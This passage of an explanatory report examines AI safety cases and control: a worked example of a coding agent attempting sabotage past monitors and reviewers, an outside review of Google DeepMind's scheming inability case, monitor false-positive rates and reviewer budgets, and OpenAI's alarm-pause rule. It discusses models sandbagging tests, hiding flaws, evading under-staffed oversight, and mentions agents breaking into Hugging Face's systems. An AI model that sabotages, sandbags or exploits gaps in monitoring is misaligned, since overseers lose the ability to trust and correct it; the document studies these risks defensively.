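Selbst and colleagues also suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element. This is useful advice for someone who would otherwise leave people out, but any deployment with a human reviewer would meet this standard, however crudely the analysis described the reviewer.

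The more demanding standard raises the problem of who decides what the goal depends on. Werner Ulrich, who developed a method for questioning boundaries in the 1980s, explains in i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022) that boundary choices cover only part of what someone might consider and serve some parties better than others. De Troya and colleagues argue that people with the power to draw boundaries can impose their own priorities without meaning to. UWV's documents discussed privacy and security at length but omitted discrimination, which may reflect what the agency was used to worrying about.

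Analysts can draw the boundary around the processes by which people develop and use AI systems, instead of starting from the model. They did this in the hazard analyses described in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which let them examine choices about data sources and labels that an analysis of the finished model would take as given.

### Four questions to ask of a frame

Using the word "sociotechnical" does not make an analysis sociotechnical. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 language technology papers on making AI behaviour socially desirable. Most of the work focused on technical matters and safety constraints, and often left unclear whose idea of desirable behaviour it used.

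Four questions help distinguish a sociotechnical frame from an algorithmic one that merely includes people. They are an interpretation of this literature, and none of the works discussed here proposes them as a test.

1. Does the analysis treat people as actors with discretion and incentives, or as parts with fixed error rates?
2. Does it include the people who set the system's parameters?
3. Who decides what counts as harm?
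4. Does it follow how people change once the system is in use?

An analysis may do well on one of these and badly on another, so the answer will often be a matter of degree.

An analyst could represent the Utah judges as a component that receives 64 recommendations to release in every 100 cases and carries out 18. That would be much better than ignoring them, and might be good enough for predicting next month's decisions, but it would not explain why judges demand bail so often, or what they would do if a new law or a political scandal made leniency riskier. For this reason, Selbst and colleagues want local incentives and decision-making cultures inside the boundary. A fixed error rate also treats every departure from the tool as a fault, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked.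 Similarly, a code reviewer may catch a planted flaw because she knows the product, and miss the next one because her manager wants the code shipped by Friday.

The people who set a system's parameters can change its effects without changing the model. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013, when the risk predictions given to judges stayed the same but the recommendations attached to them changed. The judges' decisions changed too, so whoever attached the recommendations influenced the terms on which defendants could leave jail. An evaluation of the predictions would have missed this. In a control protocol, the comparable choices include the size of the audit budget and how suspicious an action must look before a monitor flags it. An analyst can calculate the best use of a given budget without asking who set it or what else they wanted to spend the money on.

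Safety, like fairness, requires judgments about what counts as harm, although people disagree more about what is fair than about whether a death is a harm. People chose RobotCorp's $10 million threshold and decided which harms to leave off its list. In *From Silos to Systems*, the analysts had to add a category for harms to individuals and groups that need not involve physical danger or poor performance, and found that tensions between values shaped what they counted as a loss. Selbst and colleagues warn that researchers can become "accidental kingmakers" when they listen mostly to the groups they already know. A company could describe in detail how its staff behave and still define harm entirely from its own point of view.

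Studies of how people use a tool need to run long enough to see that use change. Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, which draws on more than a million criminal cases, found a significant change in how judges set bail, but the change eroded as they returned to their old habits. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges sentencing people for serious crimes also appeared to use the scores less over time. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies to learn how people will respond to a tool, but a pilot that ended while judges were still paying attention to the scores would have overstated the tool's lasting effect.

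Selbst and colleagues also advise strongly resisting a new technology when its social setting is too complex to model. Taken strictly, this advice would count against deploying the agent at RobotCorp, which cannot foresee how continued use may change its employees' behaviour. A company that goes ahead anyway could keep measuring how its reviewers work and treat its safety claim as provisional, but it would need to decide in advance how much change would make it withdraw the claim.

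## How is a claim about a whole system argued, and what did outside reviewers find missing?

A company that treats its safety claim as provisional has to write down what the claim depends on, or nobody will notice when one of those things changes. Engineers do this in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a University of York critique of AI safety cases, dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. According to Buhl and colleagues, they spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. In a safety case, a company has to show that its system is safe enough, rather than that it followed the rules. Readers of the case start by assuming that the system is not safe enough.

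### The steps of a safety case

The author begins with a top-level claim, which everything else in the case has to support, and then specifies the setting in which it holds, such as the model version, what the model can access and who uses it. The author next breaks the claim into smaller claims that would together make it true, and continues until each is small enough to support with evidence, such as test results or staffing records. Every step also needs a reason why the smaller claims are sufficient, because otherwise readers have to guess what the evidence proves.

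The author must also look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. A defeater, if true, would either make a claim false or mean that the evidence no longer supports it. For example, a poor test score doesn't show that a model lacks an ability if the model might have underperformed on purpose. Under Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's 2021 method for building and examining safety cases, a case is unfinished until the author has answered each defeater, or has assessed the risk it leaves and had someone accept that risk.

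The developer usually writes the case and an independent party reviews it. An authority, such as a board or a regulator, then decides.

### A short case for the coding agent

The manager whose engineers use a coding agent might receive this top-level claim from her staff: even if the agent tries to sabotage the product, the chance that it causes serious damage in the next three months is below 2 in 100. Serious damage means a loss of more than $1 million, or any injury. The claim covers one version of the agent, which can submit changes to one product but cannot release them. A monitor checks every change and sends the suspicious ones to code reviewers. The staff support the claim with six premises, whose figures are invented for this example.

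| Premise | What it is about | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hides flaws no better than the testers who planted flaws in an exercise | The model | The agent may have underperformed when the company measured its skill |
| The monitor flags 90% of such flaws | The monitors | The testers may have planted flaws that were too much alike |
| Code reviewers recognise 80% of the flaws they examine | The people | They may have known that an exercise was under way |
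| Code reviewers examine every flagged change before release | The organisation | Nobody has promised more reviewers if the agent writes more code |
| The company withdraws a flawed release before it does serious damage 95% of the time | The organisation | The figure comes from ordinary bugs, which nobody designed to stay hidden |
| The company stops using the agent after the first sabotage it finds | The organisation | Staff may take the sabotage for an honest mistake |

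If the agent submitted 100 sabotaged changes, the monitor would flag 90 and the code reviewers would recognise 72 of those. The remaining 28 of the 100 would reach customers, and the company would withdraw all but one or two of them in time. Each attempt therefore has about a 1.4% chance of doing serious damage. Otherwise the company finds the flaw, and if it then stops the agent, there is no second attempt and the total risk stays at about 1.4%.

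The claim depends heavily on the premise about stopping the agent. If the staff fixed each flaw as if it were an honest mistake and left the agent running, the chance of serious damage after 50 attempts would be about one in two. If the code reviewers had time to examine only half of the flagged changes and their managers let the rest through, 64 of every 100 sabotaged changes would reach customers and about three would do serious damage. The claim would then fail even though the model, the monitor and the reviewers' skill had not changed.

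Multiplying the rates also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A flaw subtle enough to get past the monitor may also take longer to notice in use, and the company would then withdraw it in time in fewer than 95% of cases. The staff would have to argue for independence separately.

Only one of the six premises is about the model, and it concerns ability rather than disposition. Three are about the organisation, and testing the agent cannot support them.

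### The case that Google DeepMind published

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued from inability, and the argument is short:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a misaligned model would need two abilities. One is "top human-level stealth", which Google DeepMind put at the 95th percentile of human ability. The other is basic situational awareness, meaning enough understanding of its own circumstances to make use of them.
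2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So it could not cause severe harm.

Google DeepMind's scheming inability safety case seems to make a claim about a model, with test results as evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, from April 2026, describes an outside review of it. The six reviewers each worked about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Bloomfield, had helped to devise. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents.

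Each team member first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, to avoid adopting a colleague's view. The team then checked the logic of every step, built its own model of the system and examined the sources that Google DeepMind had cited. Finally, it wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that the published case has not established its conclusion, and it doesn't have to show that the model will do harm.

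The team tried throughout to prove that the system was unsafe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. A review done this way will produce a long list of faults. But the team also praised the case as clear, thoughtful and unusually open about its weak points. Most developers had published nothing that outsiders could scrutinise as easily.

### What the case left undefined

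Because Google DeepMind had not specified the system, the review team wrote its own description of it, with eleven components. These included the software that assembles the model's instructions, the model's memory and tools, the monitors, the logs, the procedure for escalating an incident, the developer who sets a task, and the reviewer who approves the result. Google DeepMind's tests had covered only one of the eleven, the language model. The other ten help determine what the model can see and do, and whether anyone would notice a problem in time.

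A model's abilities can also depend on the components around it. A language model may know little about the company that runs it but learn a lot from its instructions and records of earlier work. The team therefore objected to treating situational awareness as something a model either has or lacks, since a model with too little of it in a test might have enough in use.

The team also found that Google DeepMind hadn't described which employees would use the model, what work they would use it for, or who would oversee them. If "internal deployment" covered all of Google, a failure could affect the billions of people who use Android.

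The developer's case did not define "severe harm", though Shah and colleagues had elsewhere described such harms as events that significantly harm humanity, and left the exact threshold to society. The review team replied that until society agrees on a threshold, the developer has to say which harms its case covers. To proceed, the team adopted its own threshold of a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands. It based this on a New York law and on guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority.

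The case was also vague about how long it would remain valid. Google DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months, but didn't tie this to any measurable change in the model. The review team thought a deeper problem was that Google DeepMind would spend those months trying to build some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, because a company that sells AI agents wants them to understand their circumstances and plan well.

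### An inability that depended on oversight

The most important gap was the lack of a justification for the argument's first step, that a model would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind answered that ordinary oversight of employees has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI that is worse at hiding than those people would also fail if the company watched it at least as closely.

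The claim that the model *could not* cause severe harm meant that it could not do so without somebody at Google DeepMind stopping it. A model that nobody was watching would not need stealth. On its first reading, the review team recorded "confusion" over whether the case argued from inability or from control. It later understood that Google DeepMind had deliberately worded the top-level claim broadly, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned.

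Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth and, independently, a 10% chance that it has enough situational awareness. If it needs both to do severe harm, the chance that it could is 1%. If oversight is so weak that the model doesn't need to hide, situational awareness is enough, and the chance is 10% for the same model. The team recommended that Google DeepMind argue that the model lacked both abilities, so that the case would still hold if one of them proved unnecessary.

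An inability claim of this kind can therefore become false without any change to the model, for example if a manager moves half the code reviewers to another project.

### Can people under ordinary oversight cause severe harm?

In the diagram of its case, Google DeepMind stated the premise that people subject to default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples". When the review team looked for this evidence, it found only a short paragraph of assertion, which it called an intuitive analogy.

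The team then offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody at either company had to hide anything. The team thought the important factors were that someone had access to a powerful system and that the ordinary checks failed.

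By the review's definition, CrowdStrike's loss was a severe harm but Knight Capital's was not, because it was less than half of the team's $1 billion threshold.

Both were also accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage. The examples are still relevant, because if a destructive update can get past a company's checks when nobody is trying to disguise it, a saboteur who submitted the same update would have to hide only the intention behind it. But we can learn very little from the accidents about how often a saboteur would succeed, since companies release vast numbers of updates, and checks that missed one disastrous update may have stopped many others. If the premise is that people *cannot* cause severe harm under ordinary oversight, one clear exception would refute it. If it is only that they rarely can, refuting it would have required failure rates, which the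 team did not have.

The team also mentions the French bank Société Générale, where in 2008 a trader's concealed bets lost about €4.9 billion. This case is a better match than either accident, because the trader was an insider who meant to deceive his employer, and the loss was well over the threshold. Google DeepMind could answer that he was one of the exceptionally skilled people its premise allows for. But by definition, one person in 20 is at or above the 95th percentile. If Google's roughly 185,000 employees were typical, more than 9,000 of them would be that good at hiding things, and the argument doesn't cover any of them.

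Besides the premise about people, the analogy requires that a company oversee its AI at least as closely as its staff, and that AI resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. Google DeepMind had itself listed reasons to doubt both of these. A developer might save money by watching AI less closely, AI might write more code than reviewers can check, and a model might act too fast for anyone to intervene or might have skills that its overseers can't follow. Google DeepMind didn't answer these doubts or estimate how much risk they left.

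### The counter-case on human oversight

The review team built on these doubts in one of the three counter-cases, arguing that nobody can assess "default oversight" without knowing who approves the model's work, how quickly they can step in, whom they alert and who can shut the model down. A company could use the term with all of these arrangements in place or none of them.

The team also doubted that oversight designed for employees would suit AI. Unlike employees, who differ from one another, copies of one model share the same weaknesses. They can also produce more work than people can read, and if the work goes well, people may trust it more and read less of it. The team also listed human failings, such as fatigue from too many alerts, but the case included no measurements of Google DeepMind's own reviewers to confirm or rule out these problems.

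Oversight may also change while the company relies on it. If engineers use an AI model to help write the monitors and tests for the next model, the oversight is no longer fully independent of what it oversees. It may still work, but the company can't reuse last year's evidence about it in this year's case without checking that evidence again.

The team suggested a modest fix in which Google DeepMind could limit the claim to a particular setting with particular oversight in place, and treat the case as void wherever that oversight is missing. This would make the claim much narrower and make clear that it is about control.

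### Product assurance and organisational assurance

The review team also argued that no company can justify deploying an AI system capable of severe harm with a safety case that contains only *product assurance*, which is evidence about the thing built, such as a model's test results. The team pointed out that aviation, nuclear power, car making and medical devices all require *organisational assurance* as well, which is evidence about the organisation and the processes that build and run the product.

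It gave four reasons, and considered any one of them enough to undermine a case built only on tests.

First, developers keep changing their models, so a company learns little about the next version from testing the current one unless it controls and rechecks each change. CrowdStrike's product had worked well for its customers until an update broke it.

A company also needs evidence that its testing equipment works. If a fault in the scoring software made every model look harmless, the results would be worthless, and running more tests on the same equipment would not reveal the fault.

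Test results don't show whether a company will keep paying for oversight when a competitor is about to release a rival model. To judge that, an outsider would want to know who has the authority to stop a deployment and whether that person can use it despite commercial pressure. Google DeepMind had named the temptation to economise on oversight as a weakness of its own case, but described no rule or body that would counter it.

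A safety case depends on the competence and candour of the people who produce it. Google DeepMind called one of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and advised readers to treat its human comparison figures with caution. The team thought a mature organisation would have caught such problems before using the results as safety evidence. That seems harsh, since Google DeepMind showed some of the candour the team wants by admitting the problem with the threshold, although admitting it did not fix it.

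The demand for organisational assurance seems to conflict with the idea that a safety case is about results. Buhl and colleagues say a list of good practices is not a safety case, even if a company follows them faithfully. A company could have a safety committee, a training programme and an excellent incident policy, and still deploy something dangerous.

The coding agent example suggests that the two can be reconciled by including evidence about the organisation in the case when it supports a premise on which the result depends. The manager's claim fails if code reviewers examine only half of the flagged changes, so she needs evidence about staffing and about who can waive a review. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would not support any of her six premises.

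### What AI developers left behind when they borrowed the method

Feakins and colleagues think that much of the trouble comes from how AI researchers adopted the safety case. Those researchers usually justify it by citing its record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. But that record supports using safety cases in AI only if developers adopt those industries' methods as well as the term, and Feakins and colleagues find that they have left out much of the methodology.

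One gap is that AI researchers have mostly written safety cases for the moment of deployment, leaving out the rest of the system's life. In established practice, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and revise it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aviation, where an engine is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development. Engineers also test the engine, for instance by simulating a collision with a bird, but the test is one part of a longer argument. In AI, a developer often tests a finished model for dangerous behaviour, finds none and offers that result as the argument for safety.

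Feakins and colleagues also object when authors attach evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence is enough. They found this omission in a published template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyber-attacks, and the review team found the same one in the DeepMind case.

Reviewers also criticized Google DeepMind's case for giving no estimate of the risk that remained after the company had done what it could, and no reason for accepting that risk. In established practice, engineers keep a running log of each hazard and what they have done about it, and a named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In Britain the usual standard is that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop only when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A risk owner also gives outsiders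 somebody to question, which they don't have when a company says only that it considers its model safe.

Feakins and colleagues read a 2025 paper by Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute as implying that arguments about an organisation and its training culture matter only for less capable systems, but they think the opposite is more plausible. The coding agent example supports their view. A more skilled agent would get more flaws past the monitor and the code reviewers, so the manager would depend more on how fast her company can withdraw a bad release and whether it stops using the agent.

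Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry. Most practitioners believe they do, but some critics think they create false confidence. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They trace the idea to the official inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. They also expect many of the quantitative methods used in older industries to work poorly for systems as unpredictable as frontier AI.

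AI could make it easier to produce safety that exists only on paper. Barrett and colleagues worry that companies will use AI to write safety cases that are coherent but that nobody at the company understands. They propose that the decision-maker sign a statement of what they do and don't understand, and be ready to explain the case, challenge it and predict the effect of changing part of it. The researchers have devised tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

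### Research paper or grounds for deployment?

The best defence of the published cases is that they are early research. Buhl and colleagues present their example only as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sufficient, even for current systems. Feakins and colleagues note that none of the AI safety case research they list had been formally peer reviewed, which they attribute to the field's speed. The review team accepted that the gaps it found reflected the state of the field and were not specific to Google DeepMind. It had also judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, which is severe for a research paper.

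Whether this defence works for Google DeepMind depends on how the company used its case, which the team could not find out. The company's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, which suggests the case was used for research. But the company also cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, to support the statement that an experimental version had not reached the level of ability that would trigger an alert. A model card is the public document that describes a model and its safety testing, so a reader would reasonably have taken the case as a reason to think the model was safe.

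Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. It had defended its general practice in August 2025, after British lawmakers accused it of a breach of trust over the delayed safety report on the same model. In Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), a spokesperson defends the company's testing and reporting and says that the AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. That responds to a complaint about transparency, but more testing of the model, whoever does it, would not supply the missing evidence about oversight.

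Barrett, who had led the review, and Bloomfield, another reviewer, later helped draft the safety case for RobotCorp. The drafters had hoped to use Google DeepMind's argument as a ready-made component, but they withdrew the premise about default oversight and relied instead on controls that RobotCorp would have to run itself. Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers need safety cases for general-purpose models that they can build their own cases on, and that frontier developers do not currently provide them.

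## How many alarms can an organisation afford to check?

The manager's claim about the coding agent failed when code reviewers had time for only half of the changes that the monitor flagged. Whether they have time depends partly on how many reviewers the company employs, which managers decide when they set the audit budget. It also depends on how many alarms the monitor raises, and managers have a good deal of control over that too. The number of alarms depends mostly on the monitor's *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless actions that it flags, and this rate changes with how suspicious an action must look before the monitor flags it, which somebody has to choose.

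### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's AI agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, such as editing a file or contacting another computer, and 10 of those actions are harmful. The *base rate*, or share of actions that are harmful, is then 1 in 100,000. The company's monitor flags 90% of harmful actions (its *detection rate*) and 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). These numbers are made up, but a manager could substitute her own.

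The monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, so the 9 true alarms are mixed in with about 10,000 false ones. A reviewer who opens an alarm has roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a harmful action.

If a check takes five minutes and a reviewer spends six hours a day on checks, she can do 72 a day. The company would need about 139 reviewers to examine every alarm, and each would find a harmful action about once every 15 working days.

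Now suppose the company employs ten reviewers. They can make 720 checks a day, which covers about 7% of the alarms. If they pick alarms at random, they will check on average fewer than one of the nine true alarms each day. The monitor still flags 90% of harmful actions, but the deployed system catches only about 6.5% of them. Ten reviewers could check every alarm only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.07% and the detection rate stayed the same.

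Even so, the monitor is worth having. With it, ten reviewers find about two harmful actions every three days. If they picked at random from the full million actions, they would find one about every 139 days.

In this example, 99.9% of the alarms are false even though the false-positive rate is only 1%. That rate is the share of harmless actions that raise an alarm, and harmful actions are so rare that nearly all alarms come from harmless ones. Psychologists call overlooking this rarity the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

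Axelsson studied software that detects intruders on computer networks. He imagined a small office whose computers produce 1,000,000 log records a day, with one security officer who probably has other duties. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, and treated every ten records as one event. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, the software could raise a false alarm on only about 1 event in 100,000, even if it caught every intrusion. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would receive about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such software more than missed intrusions do.

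When he compared this requirement with published tests, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best came close to meeting it. Those results are now very old, but his reasoning about growth has held up better. He expected faster computers to produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions, which would lower the base rate and make the problem worse.

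If the company doubles the number of AI agents and the new ones never do anything harmful, it will get twice as many false alarms and need about 278 reviewers. A manager who approves the new agents but no new reviewers halves the share of alarms that get checked, perhaps without realising that this is a decision about safety.

### What a stricter threshold does to detection

A company that can't afford 139 reviewers can make its monitor less sensitive. Many monitors score how suspicious each action looks and flag any action that scores above a threshold the company chooses. Raising the threshold removes false alarms, but also some true ones, because some harmful actions look only slightly suspicious.

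How many it removes depends on the monitor. For illustration, suppose that the scores of harmless actions follow a bell curve, and that those of harmful actions follow another of the same width but centred on a higher score. If the curves are far enough apart to give the monitor its 90% and 1% at the original threshold, stricter thresholds have these effects:

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Alarms a day | Reviewers needed | Harmful actions missed a day |
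|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10,009 | 139 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 1,007 | 14 | 3 |
| 0.07% | 66% | 707 | 10 | 3.4 |
| 0.01% | 46% | 105 | 2 | 5.4 |

The software is the same in every row. The company goes from 139 reviewers to ten by letting the monitor miss more than three times as many harmful actions. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, and because harmful actions are rare, a company has little data for estimating the real curves. But Axelsson describes the same trade-off in the detectors he reviewed.

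With only ten reviewers, though, the stricter threshold is much better. At a false-positive rate of 0.07%, they can examine every alarm, including the 6.6 true ones. At 1%, they get far more alarms than they can examine and find only 0.65 harmful actions a day. So a system whose monitor detects 90% of harmful actions can be less safe than one whose monitor detects 66%. Outsiders can learn very little about a system's safety from its monitor's detection rate unless the company also publishes the false-positive rate and the number of reviewers.

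### Putting a price on a miss

A company could choose its threshold by asking what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful action through. If the company flags the action, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that it has paid for a false alarm. If it doesn't, there is a chance of *p* that it has missed something harmful. Flagging is therefore cheaper on average when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_FA, which rearranges to:

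*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

This is a simple case of a general theory of decisions in which different errors carry different penalties. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out that theory for machine learning.

Suppose a check costs $5 of a reviewer's time and a missed harmful action costs $50,000. The company should check any action with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. If a miss costs $1 million, the threshold drops to about 1 in 200,000. That is half the base rate, so the company should check even actions the monitor provides no information about.

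The rule doesn't depend on the number of reviewers. A company that followed it would estimate the costs, calculate the threshold and then hire enough people to check the alarms. It could instead fix the number of reviewers first and raise the threshold until they can check every alarm. That choice implies a cost for a miss, even if nobody states it.

In the table, going from ten reviewers to 139 adds about 9,300 checks a day, at a cost of about $46,500, and catches 2.4 more harmful actions, or about $19,000 for each one. If the company could afford this but stays with ten reviewers, it is acting as though stopping a harmful action were worth less than $19,000. That is inconsistent with believing that a typical miss would cost $50,000.

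The rule has practical difficulties. It requires a probability, but a suspicion score may only rank actions from less to more worrying. It also assumes that reviewers will recognise a harmful action when they see one. An average cost may be a poor guide when a few misses could be catastrophic, or when the loss is a death and people disagree about whether to price it at all. These difficulties make the answer less precise, but a company that refuses to estimate the costs still has to set a threshold.

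### Who supplies the costs, and who bears them

Elkan explains how to avoid an economically incoherent table of costs, but a coherent table can still leave out the losses that some people bear.

The company usually supplies both figures. It bears most of the cost of a false alarm, through reviewers' wages and delays to its work, but much of the cost of a miss may fall on customers or on strangers who never agreed to the risk. If a miss does $50,000 of damage and the company expects to pay for only $5,000 of it, the threshold that suits the company is about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Its analysts could apply the formula correctly and still check far too few alarms from everyone else's point of view.

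False alarms can also hurt outsiders, for instance when a company blocks a customer's legitimate work, and they may hurt some groups more than others.

Sometimes the distortion is in the opposite direction, and analysts pass on too many alarms. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with 21 people at seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks and investigate alarms. Several of these centres were firms that monitor other companies' networks for a fee. Their analysts said they passed on many alarms, partly because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines if they held back one that mattered. Passing on a false alarm did the firm little harm, because the customer had to spend the time checking it.

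Managers and analysts in the same organisation may also judge the burden of checking alarms differently, because managers see the wage bill while analysts see the queue of alarms. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) found disagreements between managers and analysts at security centres that they thought could make the centres less effective.

### What security staff mean by a false alarm

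The title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study comes from one interviewee, who estimated that 99% of his centre's alarms were false positives and added that "we still have to look at them". That figure is a share of alarms, like the 99.9% in the example above, so the false-positive rate could still be very low. It is also one person's impression. In a survey the researchers ran before the interviews, one analyst reported that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200.

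Most of the false positives that interviewees complained about were what one called *benign triggers*. The software had correctly found what it was told to look for, but there was an innocent explanation. For example, some programs raise an alarm whenever they find an outdated version of Java, and many companies knowingly use old versions. Another interviewee described a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. The monitoring firm could not switch the alarm off, because a real attack might use the same words.

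A company's false-positive rate therefore depends partly on what the company is willing to tolerate. If its managers decide to keep the old Java, the alarms about it are false positives that analysts still have to deal with. The same alarms are true positives if the managers decide that outdated software is a threat, so testing the monitor alone can't show which alarms are false.

Studies may disagree about false positives partly because analysts who don't count benign triggers as false report fewer of them. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Kokulu and colleagues' interviews suggested that analysts did not see false positives as a major problem. In Alahmadi and colleagues' own survey, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and only two disagreed. Both samples were small, and Alahmadi and colleagues recruited theirs through senior staff, so neither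 result is strong evidence of how common the problem is.

Alahmadi and colleagues also warn that too many alarms in any system make people less responsive. Hospital staff call this *alarm fatigue*. When bedside monitors sound all day for patients who need no help, nurses and doctors may respond more slowly, turn the volume down or stop noticing. The calculation for the million actions doesn't account for this, because it is based on each reviewer taking the last alarm of the day as seriously as the first.

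It is less clear how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this, so he drew on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. They suggested to him that most operators would already have lost faith in a device if half its alarms were false. A centre where 99% of alarms are false is far past that point, yet Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees were still opening them, presumably because their job required it.

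An organisation can receive a correct alarm and fail to act on it, as the American retailer Target did in 2013. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that intruders installed software on Target's network to steal customers' card details, and a detection system that had cost $1.6 million flagged it. Target's security centre in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to the one in Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The system could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

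Alahmadi and colleagues say this decision was not unusual. Detection tools raise so many false alarms that most centres don't trust them to do anything that might interrupt business. That is reasonable when a mistaken deletion could close the tills in hundreds of shops. But the decision meant that whatever caused an alarm would continue unless someone at Target responded.

### Half an hour to show that an alarm is false

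*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research paper, treats the response to an alarm as a policy to be chosen. An organisation that acts on every alarm responds to many false ones, while one that ignores alarms wastes the money it spent on the detector. The paper analyses policies based on waiting times. An organisation that waits must also decide what happens in the meantime and what to do if the doubt remains when the time runs out.

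After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced a 30-minute rule for checking alarms, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When monitoring finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. It expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

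Under OpenAI's rule, an alarm stops the activity unless somebody clears it, whereas at Target the intrusion continued unless somebody acted on the alarm. OpenAI's rule treats an unnecessary pause as much less harmful than an attack on another company, so even a modest remaining chance that the alarm is real justifies stopping.

The activity can continue while the teams investigate. OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, so the two periods could add up to an hour, which is longer than Knight Capital's faulty software took to do its damage.

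eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that staff who cannot clear an alarm in time will see the process "immediately halted". OpenAI's own wording is weaker. It "expected" its teams to pause, and it described this as the current implementation. A research team with a deadline might argue that it needs another ten minutes, and the statement doesn't explain who would settle the argument.

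It is hard to prove conclusively that an alarm is false, so the rule could lead to many pauses if many alarms received the highest priority. OpenAI decides which alarms do, so if the pauses became too disruptive, it could narrow the definition of a top-priority alarm and keep the 30-minute rule, which would look as strict as before. OpenAI did not say how many top-priority alarms it expected, what share would be false or how many people would be on call to answer them, so an outsider cannot work out whether 30 minutes is enough.

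OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly another 20 units of computing for every 100 that its models use in the work being watched, although the amount varies a good deal between workloads. The estimate leaves out the time of the people who answer the alarms and the research that stops while they do.

OpenAI also had to decide which activities to monitor. It had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. In August it required the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as one it calls Sol could use tools. For Astra, which it thought might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to all use with tools. A company can always save money by monitoring fewer activities, because it doesn't have to watch the ones it drops or check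 false alarms from them.

According to eWeek, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the company would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says that absorbing this cost adds to OpenAI's financial burden as it prepares to go public. It also cites Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, who thought the effort looked genuine but said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure. OpenAI pays for the monitoring and the pauses, but its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so other companies would also be at risk if competition led OpenAI to cut the monitoring.

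### One second in Tempe

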